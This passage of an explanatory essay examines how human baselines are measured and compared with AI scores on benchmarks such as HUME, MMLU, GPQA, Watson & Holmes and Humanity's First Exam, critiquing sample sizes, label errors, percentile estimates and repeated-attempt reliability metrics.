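The best model's score falls just outside that interval, which the researchers count as a significant difference. But that score is also uncertain, with an interval of about 6 to 67 from the same 30 pairs. If the two scores were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one study in six. Because the person and the model rated the same pairs, an analysis of the individual ratings could be more sensitive. All 13 models scored below the annotator, which makes a real human lead more likely, but one annotator can't show how well Arabic speakers in general would do.

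Even if the lead is real, it may have explanations other than culture. The texts in this dataset are news articles averaging about 2,000 characters, and MTEB allows models to cut off long texts. The best of the 13 models on these articles was Jasper, which was built for English, so the comparison may have lacked a strong Arabic system. GPT-5, given the same instructions as the annotator, scored 57.1, well within the human interval.

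The Arabic sentiment task gives somewhat firmer evidence that people outperformed these embedding models. One person labelled 95% of 40 texts correctly, compared with 77.5% for the best embedding model. But the large language models scored between 85.5% and 95%, so AI systems in general did not share the embedding models' weakness.

El Assadi and colleagues explain the result on the Russian part of the same similarity dataset differently. The annotator scored 58.7 and the best model 69.5, and they blame the data, which contain advertisements, page numbers and badly extracted text. They also found pairs with the top similarity rating even though one article contained much more information than the other. These are good reasons to distrust the Russian labels, but nobody reported the same check on the Arabic ones. The paper also lists the Russian task among those with low agreement, although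 only one person annotated it.

### When low agreement points to a bad task

El Assadi and colleagues conclude that models do best, relative to people, where people agree least. This holds fairly well in their results for clustering and similarity, but not within classification or reranking. One would expect low agreement to favor models whether it came from arbitrary labels, missing rules or careless annotators. Two people who give different answers can't both match a single gold label, so disagreement lowers the human score.

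English sentiment is a counterexample. The two annotators agreed even less than on emotion, with a kappa of 0.24 against 0.39. But the large language models, given the same instructions, matched between 93% and 100% of the gold labels. Unless the models had memorised the dataset, the instructions and texts were enough to recover nearly all the labels, so the low agreement probably came from the annotators. On emotion, the same models did no better than people.

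El Assadi and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers improve or remove tasks with a kappa below 0.4 or a correlation between annotators below 0.6. This rule would also apply to English sentiment and to STSBenchmark, a similarity test that they list among their reliable tasks. With two annotators and 40 items, low agreement is a good reason to inspect a task but not enough to remove it. An inspection could start by checking whether a third person or a language model can recover the labels from the instructions.

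Annotators can also score below the best model when they largely agree with one another. In English reranking, their judgments correlated at 0.64 to 0.85, yet they averaged 87.2 while the best model scored 96.4. One reason may be that annotators could only mark documents as relevant or not, while a model ranks every document, and the score depends on the order.

The paper reports significant differences between people and the best model on 14 of the 26 combinations. Seven of these are clustering or reranking tasks, where the "95% interval" is the range between the two annotators' scores. Such a range contains the median annotator's score only half the time. On one reranking task with 20 queries, the interval runs from 83.6 to 86.8, and it is this narrow mainly because the two annotators happened to score alike.

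The overall ranking is no more secure. El Assadi and colleagues want to replace the arXiv, emotion and Russian similarity datasets. Without those three, people would move from fourth place to first, averaging 81.1 against 80.7 for Jasper. But people did worse than the best model on all three, so removing these datasets favours people, just as SuperGLUE favoured them by selecting tasks that were hard for BERT.

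## Tests for current models: which people, how much time, how many attempts

HUME's human scores came from three of its co-authors. Other benchmarks have compared AI models with crowdworkers, undergraduates, top exam candidates and scientists with doctorates, so "above human level" means something different on each.

### MMLU: an expert score that nobody measured

MMLU has 14,042 test questions with four options each, in 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to law. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who released it in 2020, reported that crowdworkers without special knowledge got 34.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They estimated that experts would get 89.8%. Many of the questions come from practice material for real exams, so they looked for the accuracy of a candidate at the 95th percentile of each exam, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Where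 they found no such figure, they made an educated guess.

GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and how good that looks depends on which human score it is compared with. Its gain over random guessing (25%) was about twice that of the crowdworkers, who scored 34.5%, but only 29% of the experts' gain.

The 89.8% estimate describes a panel with a top candidate for every subject, so no single person is likely to reach it. Even the panel would probably score less on MMLU itself, because MMLU contains many mistakes, while official exams have carefully checked answers. Gema and colleagues re-examined 5,700 MMLU questions in 2024, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.5% of the whole test has errors. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. Some questions had the wrong gold label, and others were unclear or had several right answers.

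If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, a panel that answered 89.8% of the questions correctly would score about 85.5%. A model that scored 87% would be ahead of this panel but nearly three points behind the published figure.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the best models score above 90% on MMLU. This is higher than both figures, so the distinction no longer affects how these models rank. MMLU is also of little use for determining which of them is better, because fewer than ten points remain and roughly one question in 15 contains an error.

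### GPQA: experts against skilled outsiders

David Rein and colleagues measured expert performance directly for GPQA. In 2023 they hired people with or pursuing doctorates to write four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the questions as "Google-proof", meaning a web search should not be enough to answer them.

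Other experts in the same field answered each question, as did three skilled outsiders with a similar level of education in a different field. The outsiders could use anything on the web except AI assistants, and they spent more than half an hour on a typical question. The experts scored 65% and the outsiders 34%.

The 31-point gap between the two groups is evidence that many of the questions have answers that a second expert can work out, and that finding them takes more than time and web access. Neither score would be much evidence without the other. If both groups had scored near 25%, the questions might have been extremely hard or the gold labels might have been wrong. If both had scored 65%, an intelligent person with a search engine could have done as well as an expert.

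The expert score is still low for questions that are supposed to have clear answers. Rein and colleagues report that it rises to 74% if one ignores clear mistakes that the experts later recognised. The remaining quarter is unexplained, though some of those questions may have been faulty.

Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Rein and colleagues kept questions that most outsiders got wrong and on which the experts agreed with the gold label, in some cases only after reading the explanation. On these questions, the original experts scored 81% and the outsiders 22%, which is below chance. Both figures result from this selection, which favoured questions that the experts happened to get right and the outsiders happened to get wrong.

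A newer group of experts gives a better estimate of human expert performance. In 2024, OpenAI recruited people with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored 69.7%. Its model o1 scored about 77%, above the new group but below the original experts. OpenAI said that o1 had surpassed human experts on the test, but that this did not make it more capable than a person with a doctorate in every respect.

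Current models score higher than all of these figures. Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later, which means the newer model missed about 11 of the 198 questions. A few faulty questions would be enough to hide any difference between the stronger models released since.

### A detective game with five players

*Watson & Holmes* is a tabletop game in which players solve a mystery by visiting locations and reading the clues there. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in a paper also called *Watson & Holmes*, turned the game into a test that people and models take in the same way. Each reads an introduction and answers questions about the case, then chooses locations one at a time, answering again after reading the text for each, until none are left. The test has 37 questions from eleven cases, which average 2,900 words. The game's makers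 do not publish the cases online, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training.

GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 0 to 3 points. A player's overall score is the average of their mean score across all stages of a case and their score at the end, so it rewards solving a case early. On a set of sample answers, GPT-4.1 gave the same grade as a human marker 87.4% of the time, and two human markers agreed 88.6% of the time.

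The players were five computer science undergraduates at University College London.

| | All stages | End of case | Overall | Estimated human percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 1.81 | 2.46 | 2.14 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | 1.79 | 2.41 | 2.10 | 98 |
| Best person | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.80 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.47 | 2.14 | 1.80 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.45 | 53 |
| Average person | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.43 | 50 |
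| Weakest person | 0.66 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 4 |

Five players are too few to calculate percentiles directly, so Leelawat and Griffin assumed that scores in the wider population follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and estimated its mean and standard deviation from the players' scores. The published percentiles match a standard deviation of 0.31. That puts o3-pro 2.3 standard deviations above the average person, which under this assumption is higher than about 99% of people.

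The 99th-percentile figure is unreliable even if the scores follow a bell curve. Dividing the squared differences by five, the number of players, gives a standard deviation of 0.31. The usual formula for estimating a population's spread from a sample divides by four instead, which gives 0.35 and puts o3-pro at the 98th percentile. With only five scores, the mean is uncertain as well as the spread. If we allow for both using Student's t-distribution, the standard tool for small samples, we would expect about 7% of similar students to beat o3-pro.

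Without assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, we know only that o3-pro beat all five students. A model better than only 55% of such students would do that in about one study in 20. Leelawat and Griffin's 95% intervals, which do assume a normal distribution, run from the 86th to the 100th percentile for GPT-5 and from 0 to the 91st for GPT-4.1.

The paper calls the 95th percentile "expert" performance. On MMLU, "expert" meant a top candidate in a professional exam, and on GPQA it meant a scientist who had, or nearly had, a doctorate. Here it means an unusually good result for a computer science student who has practised on one case.

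The scoring also matters. On average across stages, o3-pro beat the best player by 0.52 points, but its lead at the final stage was only 0.16, so about three-quarters of its overall lead came from better answers while the evidence was incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with the best player overall but scored lower at the final stage. The models may be better at drawing conclusions from slight clues. But student players who wrote little until the case became clear would have lost points, and Leelawat and Griffin wonder whether more discussion after the practice case would have helped them see how much early answers counted.

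The other difficulty is time. Players earned an hourly wage and could take as long as they liked, and the median case took 59 minutes. Across the five players, someone who took 50% longer tended to score 0.60 points higher, which is more than o3-pro's lead over the best player. But the slower players may have been better or keener. The top scorer on each case received double pay, and Leelawat and Griffin suspect that players who expected to lose tried less hard.

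Tests of this kind often use small groups of people. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants. Its developers once reported that people outscored every model they had tested, the best of which scored 81.9%, but they have since crossed out that claim. Nine participants are too few for a 1.8-point lead, or its disappearance, to show much about people in general.

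### Right once and right every time

The best models now pass so many tests on a single attempt that researchers have started asking whether they can do it again. If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly, and its attempts are independent, then over k attempts

chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance that every answer is right = pᵏ

If a model has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task, it has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts and a 66% chance of succeeding in all four. Researchers write the first measure as pass@k and the second as passᵏ, where k is the number of attempts, and the two are easy to confuse.

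Two models with the same average score can differ greatly in how many tasks they solve on every attempt and how many they solve at least once. Suppose one model always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others, while a second has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both average 60% on a single attempt. Over 20 attempts, the first still solves 60% of the tasks every time, while the second solves almost none every time but nearly all at least once.

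*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 office tasks, 20 times each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.3%, but second on solving a task all 20 times, with 46.9%. On the 17 engineering simulation tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of solving a task within three attempts and a 77.1% chance of solving it three times in a row.

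These tasks are hard for people too, but *Humanity's First Exam*, by Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), applies the same standard to questions that are supposed to be easy. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question, called the seed, and three close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

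Of the 18 models, the best five scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts. On whole families they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% on single attempts and passed 92.4% of families. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed only about 70% (0.978¹⁶), so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. Such a model is easier to work with than one whose errors are scattered, provided the user knows which families it fails.

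Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the exam has 228 text-only questions and 316 with an image. Errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a direction or miscounting objects, made up 73% of all wrong answers. The text questions are 42% of the exam, so models got them wrong at most about half as often as the image questions. Letting models reason for longer also helped much more on the text questions. The overall 85.8% therefore understates how consistent these models are on language tasks. In this exam, those tasks include following rules for manipulating symbols and obeying an instruction to avoid something.

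### How easy the easy questions were for people

Kelly and colleagues describe their exam as "elementary tasks that a majority of humans can complete". *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four people attempted the seed questions independently, that at least three of them answered each seed question in the final set correctly, and that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

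That is lower than the best five models' single-attempt scores, although the models also answered the variants. It also probably overestimates human accuracy. A question that half of all people get wrong has a 31% chance of being answered correctly by at least three people out of four, so the rule lets in some questions only because the people who tried them happened to do well.

Faisal gives no human score for whole families, but nobody can pass a family without answering its seed correctly. If the 90.8% covers the seeds in the final exam, the average rater could pass at most 90.8% of the families, less than GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. The real figure would be lower, since people also make mistakes on variants. The exam shows that models are less reliable than a single attempt suggests, but not that people are more reliable than the best models.

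People's consistency is hard to measure by repeating a question, because someone who sees it four times will remember the answer. Researchers could instead give each person four variants of each question, spread over several days, and count how often all four answers are right.

People get simple questions wrong, so the raters' errors may not be due to bad labels. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of questions about real scenes, while people were more accurate than all the untrained models on questions about simulated scenes. The researchers rechecked every question that both human participants had missed, and the label was right each time.

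### Tests built from questions that models missed

A seed question entered *Humanity's First Exam* only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, which gave the models up to 20 chances to fail. A question that each model answers correctly 97% of the time would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one error in 20 attempts, so the filter let in questions that models missed only occasionally as well as those that exposed lasting weaknesses.

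The scores therefore measure performance on questions near known weak points. The same models would presumably do better on simple questions that nobody had selected this way. LAMBADA had the same problem more severely, since its makers removed every passage that was easy for simple language models. The effect should be smaller here, because the filter applied to the seeds, and three-quarters of the questions are variants. Comparing each model's scores on seeds and variants would give some idea of the effect's size.

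The choice of the five models may also have affected the ranking. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the exam was more likely to include questions that Google's and Anthropic's models get wrong. OpenAI's models took the top two places on single attempts. They may well be the most reliable, but the comparison would have been fairer with an equal number of models from each company.

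Another risk of selecting questions that models fail is that a wrong gold label can make a question look hard. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong labels, and that models answer 80% of the sound ones correctly. Removing every question where the models' answers match the label leaves 194 sound questions and all 30 mislabeled ones, which raises the share of wrong labels from 3% to 13%.

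This may have happened to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The University of Sydney (2026) explains that first scores were low because the exam's makers rejected any question that a leading model could answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had wrong or physically impossible answers. It chose questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the rate for the whole exam could differ.

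Human answers help protect against mislabelled questions. If three out of four people independently give the answer in the key, the key is probably right, so the requirement in *Humanity's First Exam* should have removed most mislabelled seeds. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, likewise checks that a question is clear and that people can solve it before considering whether models fail. According to the paper, this last step only keeps the test challenging and doesn't determine whether a question is valid.

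### Whether checkable answers need a human score

Some answers can be checked without asking what most people would say. First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Each system had one attempt at each problem, and about 30 expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system wrote each one.

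The case for doing without a human baseline is strong here. The mathematicians' own proofs show that the problems are feasible, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on how many people could have found it. A fair human score would also be very expensive, because few mathematicians could attempt problems in ten different specialisms. For some achievements, there is no human score to compare with. Kelly and colleagues list, among recent achievements of language models, a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

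Someone who wants to use a system may not need a comparison with humans. A company that relies on software to read signs cares how often the software fails, even if its employees would fail as often. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues also lets developers leave out human scores for reasons such as cost.

Checking an answer doesn't show how difficult the question was. A system that solves seven problems out of ten might have solved seven that a specialist could finish in an afternoon, or seven that took a year. People have solved all ten, but only because the organisers chose solved problems, so the human score of 100% doesn't measure how many an individual mathematician would solve. Recording how many hours each problem took its human solver would take little effort and would make the result much easier to interpret.

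First Proof's referees also scored how clearly each solution was written and how well it credited earlier work. These scores depend on judgment, so a clarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what the same referees would give a mathematician's proof. The referees could score the human proofs too, unlabelled and mixed in with the others, which would take ten more reviews.

One verified solution is enough to show that a task is feasible, so a reliable way to check solutions can replace a human baseline for that purpose, but not for measuring how hard the task is. Anyone who claims that a system is better than people still has to test people, under conditions that readers can compare with the system's.
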